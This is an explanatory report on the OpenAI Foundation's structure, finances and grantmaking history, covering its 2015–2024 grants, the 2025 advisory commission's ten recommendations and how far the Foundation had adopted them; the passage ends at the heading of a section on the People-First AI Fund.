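# The OpenAI Foundation as a philanthropic institution

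## What the OpenAI Foundation is and how charitable foundations work

The OpenAI Foundation is a US nonprofit corporation that makes charitable grants and controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. It was called OpenAI, Inc. until October 2025, when a restructuring gave it ordinary shares in the company. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), those shares and its rights to more make it the country's largest charity by assets, which were estimated at about $167 billion at the end of 2025.

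The OpenAI Foundation's mission, according to its home page, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The nonprofit's Articles of Incorporation, its founding legal document, include the same purpose and contrast it with "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a public campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, interprets the Articles to mean that building AGI is only one way to pursue this purpose, and that the purpose takes priority if the two conflict.

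The foundation's mission is so broad that it rules out very few grants. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Taylor divides the work into using AI on humanity's hardest problems and preparing society for the new problems AI brings. Alzheimer's research, AI literacy classes and independent safety tests of AI models all fit. The mission alone doesn't determine how much money each should get.

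In 2015 the founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit, believing that a public charity was the most effective vehicle for the mission, according to a letter from OpenAI (2025) to California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets on the public's behalf. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to expand its research and bring its products to users. From April to July 2025 a temporary advisory commission gathered views on what the charity should do with its resources. On October 28, 2025 OpenAI announced that it had completed the recapitalization, the restructuring that gave the nonprofit its ordinary shares and its present name. On March 24, 2026 the Foundation named its first senior staff and said it expected to put at least $1 billion into its programs over the next year. On December 1, 2026 the New York Times reported on the first tax filing since the restructuring.

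### Shareholder and controller

The Foundation owns stock in the company, as other investors do. When the recapitalization closed, it held 26 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth, and that the nonprofit will use it to fund philanthropy.

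The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. Its quarter of the ordinary shares would not normally give it that control, but it alone holds special voting and governance rights that do. Not For Private Gain qualifies this in its review of the final terms, saying that the nonprofit has the sole right to hire directors but a non-exclusive right to fire them. The review also lists a power to halt the release of an AI model on safety grounds.

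The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. It has the same mission as the Foundation, which can pursue that mission by giving money away or by steering the company. These two approaches may conflict. For example, halting a model could serve the mission but lower the value of the shares that fund the grants.

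Charities that control large companies are more common in Europe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) cites the usual comparison, Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls pharmaceutical companies and uses its ownership stake to fund research and global health. Critics told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

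The OpenAI Foundation has emphasized different parts of its relationship with the company. In an August 2026 recruiting notice, it called itself a separate corporation that "operates independently" of the company in support of its charitable mission. Three weeks later, when announcing a new director, it again called itself separate but added that it controls the company and holds a significant stake in it. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a parent and its subsidiary are distinct legal persons, but the first leaves out most of the relationship.

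### Two sources of "OpenAI" grants

Either corporation can give money away under the OpenAI name, and press reports often confuse the two. In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) named the Foundation as the donor, but also called the grants the largest outside philanthropic commitment "the artificial intelligence giant" had made and attributed the details to "the company". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026), which covers the $1 billion plan of March 2026, says OpenAI plans to invest the money "through its nonprofit arm" and describes the company as making the hires. An Associated Press story on the same plan, Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), attributes the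 pledge to the Foundation.

The Foundation provides the money in both of those cases. It is less clear who funds a $2 million program of research grants on the harms of AI, introduced in late 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits the program to "OpenAI" in an article mostly about the Foundation, and does not specify which corporation pays.

A Foundation grant comes from charitable assets and belongs in the Foundation's Form 990, the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its assets, grants, pay and dealings with insiders. A company grant comes from a business's money, so it doesn't count toward the Foundation's pledges or show how fast the charity is spending, even if it does just as much good.

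### Public charity or private foundation

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organizations, the main class of tax-exempt charities, into public charities and private foundations. *EO operational requirements*, a guidance page from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), separates them mainly by how much the public is involved. Public charities, which include churches, schools and hospitals, generally get more of their support from the general public or from government. A family or small group typically controls a private foundation, and its money comes from a few sources and from investment income. The Gates Foundation is one example. The IRS presumes that a new charity is a private foundation unless it requests public charity status and qualifies.

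Private foundations get less public scrutiny, so the law regulates them more tightly. Another IRS guide lists a tax on net investment income, strict limits on self-dealing (transactions between a foundation and its insiders), a required yearly distribution, limits on business holdings, and restrictions on certain investments. Violations can lead to taxes on the directors as well as the foundation. The required distribution, the best known of these rules, is about 5 percent of investment assets each year. According to Nolo's *IRS Charity Classification*, private foundations also file a different return, the 990-PF.

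Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so the 5 percent rule does not apply to it, though state charity law still limits what it may do with its assets. It looks more like a private foundation under the tax agency's general description, since a small board runs it and nearly all its wealth comes from one company. After the recapitalization, some commentators speculated that it had become one. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill of UCLA, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity.

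If the OpenAI Foundation were classified as a private foundation, it would have to distribute billions of dollars every year, given its size. The limits on business holdings would also be awkward, because its main asset is about a quarter of a company it controls.

### Endowments, payout rates and the stages of a grant

Many grant-making foundations fund their grants largely from the returns on an endowment, which is a pool of invested assets. The payout rate is a year's charitable spending divided by assets. If a foundation's investments earn 7 percent a year and it pays out 5 percent, it can keep giving indefinitely, and the endowment still grows a little before inflation. A higher payout rate gives recipients more money now but may leave less for later.

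This model depends on the foundation being able to turn assets into cash when grants fall due. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) notes that the OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a single illiquid stake. A stake is illiquid if its owner cannot sell large amounts of it quickly without lowering the price or breaking limits on sales.

Charities also announce money at different stages of giving, and the amounts can differ widely. Suppose a charity called the Harbor Fund has $200 million in assets. In January it announces that it will give $30 million to lung research over three years. This is a commitment, a public promise of money that the fund doesn't yet owe to any particular recipient. During the year its board awards $12 million to four named hospitals, which is an approval. The hospitals receive their awards in installments, and the $5 million Harbor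 has paid them by the end of December is the disbursement.

A newspaper could accurately report any of the three figures. Harbor's payout rate for the year, counting money paid, is $5 million divided by $200 million, or 2.5 percent. If Harbor were a private foundation, it would have had to distribute about $10 million and would be about $5 million short, but it is a public charity and has broken no payout rule. Suppose that Harbor's assets are all shares in one company and the share price doubles. The fund is then worth $400 million, and the payout rate falls to 1.25 percent even though hospitals received the same $5 million.

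The Foundation has money at each of these stages. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion for health and for AI resilience, its term for the institutions and defenses a society needs to limit the harms of AI. This is a commitment, and OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline for paying it. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news item on the December tax filing, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars. The March announcement used the word "invest", which could mean approving grants or paying them out. Whether the Foundation has already done what it planned in March depends on which meaning applies.

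Some announced funding is past the commitment stage but not yet paid out. In June 2026, for example, the AI resilience program was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants, according to Inside Philanthropy.

Grants also differ in how much freedom they give the recipient. A recipient can spend an unrestricted grant on any part of its charitable work, including rent and salaries, but must spend a restricted grant on an agreed project. The community grants of December 2025 were unrestricted.

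### Directors and staff

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and most of the other directors also sit on both. Taylor was co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and now runs an AI startup, Sierra. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, is also a Foundation director. Sue Desmond-Hellmann has the most direct experience of giving on this scale because she ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. The board that Inside Philanthropy profiled in June 2026 also included Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency; the financier Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

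Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees safety and security practices at both the company and the Foundation. AI safety here means work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including keeping them under human control.

The board has grown since June. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the financial company BNY, were joining the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. He led research on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Christiano and Kolter are directors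 of the Foundation only and attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

The staff is much newer than the board. In January 2026, an OpenAI spokeswoman did not answer The Chronicle of Philanthropy's questions about how the Foundation was set up to make grants. In a March note, Taylor introduced five staff members. Jacob Trefethen was to lead life sciences and curing diseases, having overseen more than $500 million in science and health grants at the funder Coefficient Giving. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, took charge of AI resilience. Anna Makanju, previously OpenAI's vice president of global impact, joined in April to lead work with nonprofits and other funders. Jeff Arnold, who had also worked at OpenAI, became director of operations, and Robert Kaiden became chief financial officer.

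By August, the Foundation had been working toward its $1 billion plan for five months. It described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 further roles, including a head of grant operations to build the systems needed for large-scale grant-making.

Taylor's note also said that the board was looking for an executive director to run the Foundation. The post was still empty on June 23, 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, and the Foundation's news page listed no appointment as of November 5. Without an executive director, the program heads have no chief executive between them and the board, most of whose members are also directors of the company.

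## Grants made before the 2025 restructuring, 2015–2024

The nonprofit gave away little in its first decade. From 2018 through 2024 it paid about $21.1 million in grants, nearly half of it to one recipient in 2020. The community grants announced in December 2025 came to almost twice that. Until 2019 the nonprofit spent its donors' money on its own research. Once the for-profit subsidiary took over that work, the nonprofit made grants from the money it had left.

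The yearly figures below come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax data; Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the 2018 return; and OpenAI's Form 990s (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*) for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The dashes are there because ProPublica's summaries do not separate out grants or name recipients.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants paid | Net assets at year end | Largest recipient |
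|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | – | $2.6 million | – |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | – | $7.1 million | – |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $0 | $2.2 million | none |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $150,000 | $30.8 million | – |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $10.25 million | $21.3 million | UBI Charitable, $10 million |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $75,000 | $19.9 million | – |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $363,333 | $18.6 million | Duke University, $333,333 |
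| 2023 | $5.0 million | $2.6 million | $21.1 million | New York University, $395,000 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $7.6 million | $14.0 million | Meridian Prime, $1 million |

### From laboratory to parent

In its early years the nonprofit received philanthropic funding itself. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to it of $30 million over three years for general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). One year's installment of $10 million would have been about 30 percent of the contributions OpenAI received in 2017. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, appears on ProPublica's lists of OpenAI directors from 2017 to 2021.

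Contributions peaked in 2018 at $49.9 million, although a donor had pledged $20 million of that the year before. The nonprofit had 113 employees that year, spent $51.5 million and made no grants, according to Siviq. It did launch two training programs, OpenAI Fellows and OpenAI Scholars. Scholars mentored and supported researchers from underrepresented communities, each of whom finished with an open-source project.

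When the research moved into the new for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's expenses fell to $3.3 million. Donors still gave $33.6 million that year, so the nonprofit's net assets rose from $2.2 million to $30.8 million. This reserve paid for most of the later grants. From 2020 through 2024, the nonprofit received $7.7 million in contributions and granted $20.9 million. Of those contributions, $5.0 million came in 2023, and the public copy of that year's tax return omits the major donor's name.

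In 2024 the nonprofit spent $7.8 million and took in about $690,000, nearly all of it investment income. It had about $14 million left at the start of 2025, enough for roughly two more years at that pace. In 2024 it paid out about 34 percent of the assets it held at the start of the year, far above the 5 percent minimum for private foundations.

The nonprofit's payout rate, a third of its recorded assets in a year, leaves out its interest in the for-profit business. The 2024 return mentions that interest, but the balance sheet shows no investment worth 5 percent or more of the nonprofit's $14.7 million in total assets. After the recapitalization, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at $130 billion, thousands of times the total assets on the 2024 return.

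### Basic-income research

In 2020, OpenAI's nonprofit granted $10 million to UBI Charitable, an organization in Oakland, California. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which some people propose as a response to AI taking over jobs. OpenAI gave the purpose of the grant only as "Support". Two years later, it listed "sponsoring a comprehensive basic income study" in a summary of the nonprofit's past charitable work, which probably refers to the 2020 grant. OpenAI did not explain in either tax return how it chose the recipient or what the study found.

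Almost all the other grant money in 2020, about $249,000, went to eight organizations, most of them civil-rights groups. They included the ACLU Foundation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Equal Justice Initiative, as well as Black Girls Code, which teaches programming. Each grant was under $50,000, and most had no evident connection to AI, which was unusual for the nonprofit.

### University ethics research

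The nonprofit paid Duke University $333,333 in 2022 and again in 2023. OpenAI described the purpose first as "Research Support" and then, in the 2023 return, as research on "AI Morality". Each payment is a third of $1 million, so the two look like installments of a larger award, but the 2024 return lists no third payment. The nonprofit also gave New York University $395,000 in 2023 for work on ethics and journalism with its Arthur L. Carter Journalism Institute.

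OpenAI reported no findings from either project. It also wrote that the nonprofit had "facilitated" a study of how large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, might affect the economy. The study examined jobs task by task and found a potentially significant effect on the US economy. International bodies including the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on it in policy discussions. But the 2022 return lists only two grants, to Duke and to a San Francisco arts company, and neither is for this study, so any help the nonprofit gave that year probably took another form.

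### Democratic Inputs to AI

In 2023 the nonprofit's Democratic Inputs to AI program funded experiments in setting up what OpenAI called "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". Such rules could cover how a chatbot should behave when users disagree, for example on a contested political question.

Seven grants, totaling $676,046, have labels that clearly tie them to the program. They went to Harvard, the University of Washington, the University of Michigan, three small organizations (AI to Benefit People, Energize AI and the Institute for Meaning Alignment) and one person in East Asia. Six other grants probably belong to the program too: one to the University of Illinois for a project named Inclusive.AI, one to an individual in the United States, and four to foreign organizations for "AI Research". If they do, the program cost about $1.18 million, or 45 percent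 of what the nonprofit gave that year.

The unlabeled grants can be counted as part of this program for two reasons. Most are for between $100,000 and $110,000, like most of the labeled grants, and OpenAI described only this program when asked on the form how it monitored its grants abroad. In the same answer, OpenAI mentioned "review factors" for evaluating recipients but did not list them. OpenAI did not report any results from the program in its 2023 or 2024 return, so it is unclear from the returns whether any of the experiments changed how its models behave.

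The source of the funding is much clearer because the nonprofit lists these grants in its own schedules. Together with the year's other grants, they add up exactly to its reported total of $2,641,712.

### Superalignment Fast Grants

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The Superalignment Fast Grants date from 2023, but the payments appear in the nonprofit's 2024 return. They came to $4.93 million, about 65 percent of its giving that year.

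Thirteen organizations received the money. Twelve were universities or academic institutes, and the other was EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that received $250,000. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, received the most, at $950,000 each. Stanford received $524,000, Harvard $518,000 and Princeton $420,000. The smallest grant, $102,000, was one of two to the University of Michigan. OpenAI listed each grant only as a "Superalignment Research Grant", with no research topic, selection criteria or findings.

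The nonprofit made two other large grants for AI safety in 2024. It gave $1 million to Meridian Prime, a New York organization, for an "AI Safety Fund", and $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, which had received the same amount in 2023. With the Superalignment grants, these bring the share for safety to 82 percent. In the last full year before the restructuring, the nonprofit mainly funded AI safety research, though on a small scale.

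The remaining $1.35 million mostly funded uses of AI in public services and economic opportunity. Operation HOPE, a financial inclusion charity, received $500,000 for research on AI and economic opportunity. It had received $250,000 the year before. Turnio, a for-profit public benefit corporation, also received $500,000, to apply language models to education, health and economics. Smaller grants supported an AI tutor for school districts and AI for small farms.

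### The cybersecurity program and the company's own giving

OpenAI's cybersecurity grant program supported the use of AI to defend computer systems. The company, rather than the nonprofit, most likely funded it. The nonprofit's returns for 2023 and 2024 name the US organizations to which it gave more than $5,000, and none of those grants is labeled as cybersecurity. A few labels are vague enough that they could include cybersecurity work, such as "Research Support" for the $50,000 given to Creative Commons in 2023.

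In the 2023 return, OpenAI reported that its for-profit entities had also given more than $15 million in support to nonprofits and research. That is over five times what the nonprofit granted that year, but the two figures are hard to compare because the $15 million includes both cash and API credits. The credits can be valuable to a charity, but they only cover free use of OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI did not say how much of the total was cash.

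The same return's description of accomplishments in 2023 names the American Journalism Project, which funds local news, as one of the nonprofit's partners, but its schedule of grants lists no payment to the project. If the partnership involved money that year, the company probably provided it.

### How the nonprofit ran its grants

Apart from the UBI Charitable grant, the nonprofit made no grant above $1 million in the years for which its returns list recipients. The median grant in 2024 was $215,000. Most of the money from 2022 onward went to research on AI or projects that used AI, and universities were the most common recipients.

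The nonprofit had no standing staff to find and oversee such projects. Its reported headcount fell from 113 in 2018 to 11 in 2020, 2 in both 2022 and 2023, and 1 in 2024. Most of the highly paid people on its 2020 payroll were technical staff. In 2024 it paid its treasurer and secretary, Chris Clark, $12,933 for what OpenAI described as a modest portion of Clark's time. A related organization paid Clark another $166,484. With so few staff, the nonprofit presumably relied on people at the company, or on its directors, to choose most of the grants.

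OpenAI's oversight of grants after payment was flexible. It wrote that it "may require" a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the recipient and the grant's size and type. OpenAI also became less open about its own records. The form asks charities how the public can see their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policies and financial statements. OpenAI answered in 2020 that documents were available on request, but by 2024 it answered that none were available "except as required by law".

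### Was the nonprofit dormant?

In March 2026, commentators described the nonprofit as having gone quiet after 2019. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* says the nonprofit "effectively went dormant as a grantmaker" when its operations moved to the for-profit, and cites the fall in expenses from $51 million to $3.3 million. Beaty used the same figures to show that the nonprofit had "significantly scaled back its activities".

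Beaty's wording fits the record better. The $51 million went to running a laboratory, and the nonprofit made no grants in 2018, so the drop in expenses reflects research moving off the nonprofit's books. Before the restructuring, it granted the most in 2020, after it had supposedly gone dormant. "Dormant" describes 2021 and 2022 fairly well, because the nonprofit granted less than $440,000 in total over those two years while holding more than $18 million.

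The usual defense of the nonprofit's grantmaking record is that grants were never the main way it served its mission, because the research was the charitable work. OpenAI took this position in its tax returns. It listed GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, among the nonprofit's accomplishments for 2020, achieved "through its control" of the for-profit. The 2023 return lists GPT-4 and the free version of ChatGPT, and the 2024 return lists the video model Sora. In both of those returns, OpenAI stressed that its related organizations were legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

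Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specializes in nonprofits, told Beaty that tax forms are poorly suited to capturing OpenAI's charitable activity. He said people tend to ask whether the wealth OpenAI creates goes to charitable purposes, but that it is equally important to ask whether its product serves humanity as the founders envisioned.

The argument that the nonprofit did charitable work beyond its grants is persuasive for the years through 2018, when it employed the researchers and paid for their work. It spent $46 million on its programs in 2018 alone. From 2020, the argument relies almost entirely on what the for-profit did. The nonprofit spent $10.9 million on programs in 2020, and all but about $615,000 of that was grants. By 2024, its program spending other than grants had fallen to about $62,000. Whether the nonprofit was doing much charitable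 work in those years therefore depends on whether building and selling AI models counts as charity when a charity controls the seller.

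## The 2025 advisory commission on the nonprofit's role

At the start of 2025, the nonprofit had about $14 million and almost no staff, but OpenAI was planning a restructuring that could make the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world. On April 2, OpenAI announced that its board had directed the company to convene a group of experts to advise on the nonprofit's philanthropy. The group would have 90 days to report on the most urgent problems nonprofits face, and the board would consider its advice "well before the end of 2025".

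OpenAI's restructuring plan at the time would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, and the restructuring needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. A week before OpenAI named the commission's members, a group of nonprofits and labor organizations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. In May, partway through the commission's work, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

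OpenAI named the commission's members on April 15 and gave them three tasks, all concerning philanthropy: advising the board on how to consult communities, collecting ideas from people in health, science, education and public services, and submitting their findings. It did not ask them who should control the company or how large the nonprofit's stake in it should be.

### The convener and the members

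Daniel Zingale convened the commission. He had advised California governors of both parties, including Gavin Newsom and Arnold Schwarzenegger, and had run the state's Department of Managed Health Care. The four members were:

- Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962 and turned 95 that April.
- Monica Lozano, a former publisher of *La Opinión*, the largest Spanish-language newspaper in the US. She had also led the College Futures Foundation, which works on access to college in California, and sat on Apple's board.
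- Robert Ross, who trained as a physician and ran The California Endowment, a statewide health foundation, for more than two decades. Zingale had been a senior vice president there.
- Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investor who once co-chaired the ONE Campaign, an anti-poverty group. Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) describes Oliver as a longtime Republican campaign fundraiser.

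Two other people worked on the report. Calvin Kia Abbasi was its principal writer, and Serena Kirk handled community outreach. Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the report says whether anyone was paid.

### How the commission gathered views

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported that it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months. It held seven listening sessions, sent formal requests for input and spoke privately with colleagues and acquaintances. Some sessions covered California's Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles and the rural north, and another was with an interfaith council. The commission wrote that the organizations represent over 7 million Americans, presumably including many union members and others who never spoke to the commission.

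Most of the listed participants are Californian. They include unions, food banks, community foundations, clinics, colleges and religious congregations. A few work mainly on AI, including the AI Now Institute, the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. LatinoProsperity and TechEquity also took part, although their leaders belonged to the coalition opposing the restructuring.

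The commission had wide access to OpenAI's senior researchers. Zingale told Newsday in July 2025 that it chose early on to have no contact with Sam Altman to stay independent. The commission wrote that it had initiated every meeting. It acknowledged that some communities were skeptical of the process because earlier researchers had taken their views and given little back.

The commission could not award grants, set the terms of the restructuring, or require the board to follow or respond to its recommendations.

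### The ten recommendations

The commission delivered its report on July 16, 2025. Much of the report's language is abstract, with many references to "civic infrastructure", and none of its ten recommendations specifies a dollar amount, payout rate or firm deadline. The Foundation can therefore easily satisfy several of them in part, and it would be hard for anyone to show that it has failed.

The commission asked the board to adopt a binding "people-first" charter covering grants, staffing and the design of OpenAI's products. It said directors should put the nonprofit's public mission first, follow strong conflict-of-interest rules and be protected from interference by the for-profit. The commission wanted OpenAI to treat oversight by the attorneys general as a strength. It also called for a fair valuation of any assets transferred to the nonprofit or governed by it.

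The commission recommended that the company guarantee the nonprofit enough funding to run its own programs in perpetuity. It said the nonprofit should then invest its endowment in things like community-owned data systems, and make grants for local organizing, worker power, education, health care, housing and AI literacy. Some of its suggested projects were unusual, such as paying an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation has displaced workers, or funding public parks as AI-free spaces.

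The commission wanted communities to help decide where the money goes. It recommended advisory structures, a way for people to register dissent, and public records of how outside input had changed the nonprofit's decisions. It also recommended that grantmaking staff serve limited terms and spend some of their time working in community organizations, and that the nonprofit adopt a written rule that its leadership will remain human. Zingale told Newsday that the proposal for human leadership was serious.

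The commission made several recommendations for responding quickly, including an emergency fund for community groups that had lost other support and a reserve of money and staff for sudden events such as a disinformation campaign. It also proposed long-term "anchor" grants to trusted organizations and open calls for new ideas.

The board responded on July 17. In its statement, OpenAI thanked the commission, called the contributions "valuable input" and promised to keep listening. It did not accept or reject any of the ten recommendations.

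### What the Foundation had done by December 2026

The comparison below draws on the Foundation's announcements, including *Supporting Communities* (2026), and on its critics. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, write as members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups. "Not adopted" means the Foundation has announced no such measure and the measure would have to be public to work. "Unknown" means the Foundation could have acted without announcing it, or the public evidence is inconclusive.

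| Recommendation | The Foundation's record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Binding people-first charter | Kept its broad mission and announced no such charter | Not adopted |
| 2. Mission-aligned investment and fair valuation | Received 26 percent of the company, but Aguilar and Bracy say no independent appraiser confirmed that this was fair | Unknown |
| 3. Independent governance and guaranteed funding | Kept control of the company, but shares most directors with it and received stock rather than guaranteed payments | Partly adopted |
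| 4. Investment in everyday systems | Funds health, jobs and community programs, with its largest pledge going to disease research and AI resilience | Partly adopted |
| 5. Emergency fund for civic groups | Created a $50 million community fund, focused on AI and innovation rather than emergencies | Partly adopted |
| 6. AI literacy | Funds community groups and local media, partly to help people understand AI | Adopted |
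| 7. Reformed grantmaking | Makes unrestricted community grants, but has announced no staff term limits or human-leadership rule | Partly adopted |
| 8. A "civic platform" of anchor grants, open calls and investment | Has made two rounds of community grants, without announcing long-term anchor funding for the recipients | Partly adopted |
| 9. Rapid-response reserve | Has announced no dedicated reserve, but could fund urgent work case by case | Unknown |
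| 10. Formal community accountability | Says community feedback shaped its 2026 fund, but has announced no standing advisory body or channel for dissent | Not adopted |

The nonprofit kept control of the company, as the commission wanted, but OpenAI had already conceded this in May. The commission's influence on the makeup of the board is also doubtful. In January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company. Christiano's appointment that September raised the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of 11. EyesOnOpenAI's *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the restructuring, notes that California's agreement with OpenAI required the appointment, which came about six weeks before the deadline.

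The commission did not ask for a specific number of outside directors, so a largely shared board does not directly contradict its advice, but it does make the requested "insulation from for-profit interference" harder to achieve. Not For Private Gain (2026) found early warning signs that the nonprofit was overseeing the company less closely than the restructuring agreements intended, perhaps because the nonprofit lacked staff and access. The report added that much of the relevant information was not public.

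The Foundation received far more funding than the commission could have counted on, but as shares rather than guaranteed payments. According to Taylor, it will get additional ownership if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The Foundation could sell shares to pay for grants without losing control, because its power over the company's board comes from a separate class of stock, as Aguilar and Bracy point out.

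Of the commission's recommendations, the emergency fund has the clearest link to later grants. Taylor wrote in March 2026 that the Foundation had launched the People-First AI Fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission". A second $50 million round, announced in October 2026, went to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. It supported community services, local journalism and the arts, which Zingale had asked OpenAI to fund. Recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

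Both rounds were meant to help nonprofits explore AI, while the commission had wanted to keep struggling organizations open. Unrestricted grants can also do that, but a food bank that is about to close and has no interest in AI would be an odd fit for the fund, even though an emergency fund would exist to help organizations like it.

The commission had also asked for significant resources immediately, but the money came more slowly. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to IT之家. Nearly all of that appears to be the community grants announced in December, almost five months after the report. The restructuring closed only in late October, which explains some of the delay. Grantmaking sped up considerably in 2026.

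The Foundation's priorities differ from the commission's. Most of the commission's report was about local organizations, civic participation and economic opportunity, which have so far received a small part of what the Foundation has promised. The two rounds of community grants total $100 million, or 0.4 percent of the $25 billion pledged for curing diseases and AI resilience. Those two programs are still consistent with the commission's advice, since it also called for advances in health and science and for independent safety research.

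The commission also wanted an independent public report card on OpenAI and its competitors after one year. The closest match is EyesOnOpenAI's report card, though the coalition had campaigned against the restructuring and graded only OpenAI. It judged OpenAI against the law and the agreement with California, rather than the commission's ten recommendations.

### Criticism of the commission

Critics saw the commission as part of the campaign to restructure OpenAI. Goldman wrote that its timing and prominent members suggested it was only partly about philanthropy, since OpenAI needed to show Bonta that it still took its charitable mission seriously. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, told Click2Houston that the commission appeared to be "a calculated distraction" from OpenAI's misuse of nonprofit assets for private gain. Goldman also suspected that the philanthropy might encourage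 nonprofits to buy OpenAI's own products.

The choice of members supports some of this criticism. OpenAI selected all five, including Zingale, and its biographies of them listed no work on AI. Four had built their careers largely in California, whose attorney general had to approve the plan. The members' extensive experience in health, education, labor and philanthropy suited the narrow task OpenAI gave them, but the nonprofit's mission concerns the effects of AGI on all of humanity.

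This lack of expertise may have affected the report. The commission listed safety among its ten strategic priorities, proposing that the nonprofit fund independent research and have outside groups try to make AI systems misbehave, but none of its ten final recommendations is specifically about safety. The commission also said little about the world outside the US, explaining that it had started where its members had the strongest ties.

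Zingale replied that AI should be in the hands of "everyday people and the community organizations that serve them". Farmworkers, tenants and teachers will live with the effects of AI, and they can describe those effects without knowing how to train a model. The commission could also get technical advice from OpenAI's researchers and the AI groups on its list. A panel of AI specialists might have written a better section on safety, but it would probably have learned less about what a rural clinic or a union training center needs.

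OpenAI had asked for ideas about philanthropy, but the commission went further in its report and demanded fair valuation, guaranteed funding, conflict-of-interest rules and continued state oversight. Aguilar's coalition was pressing for some of the same things. Because the advice was not binding, however, OpenAI could take credit for consulting the public while its board decided which parts to follow.

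It is unclear whether the commission helped OpenAI win state approval. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta credited a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" for OpenAI's concessions on safety and charitable assets. Huerta's involvement may have made the plan easier for a Democratic attorney general to accept, but no public evidence shows that it changed Bonta's decision. It did not win over the coalition, which was still calling for scrutiny of the restructuring in July 2026, when Bonta's office was investigating OpenAI.

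## Community grants through the People-First AI Fund, 2025–2026

In July 2025, OpenAI responded to the advisory commission's report by promising $50 million to community nonprofits through what became the People-First AI Fund. That was more than three times what its nonprofit had at the start of the year, so the promise depended on new money. In *Supporting nonprofit and community innovation*, OpenAI listed economic opportunity, healthcare and community-led research among the fund's areas of interest, and welcomed groups with no experience of AI.

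### The first open call

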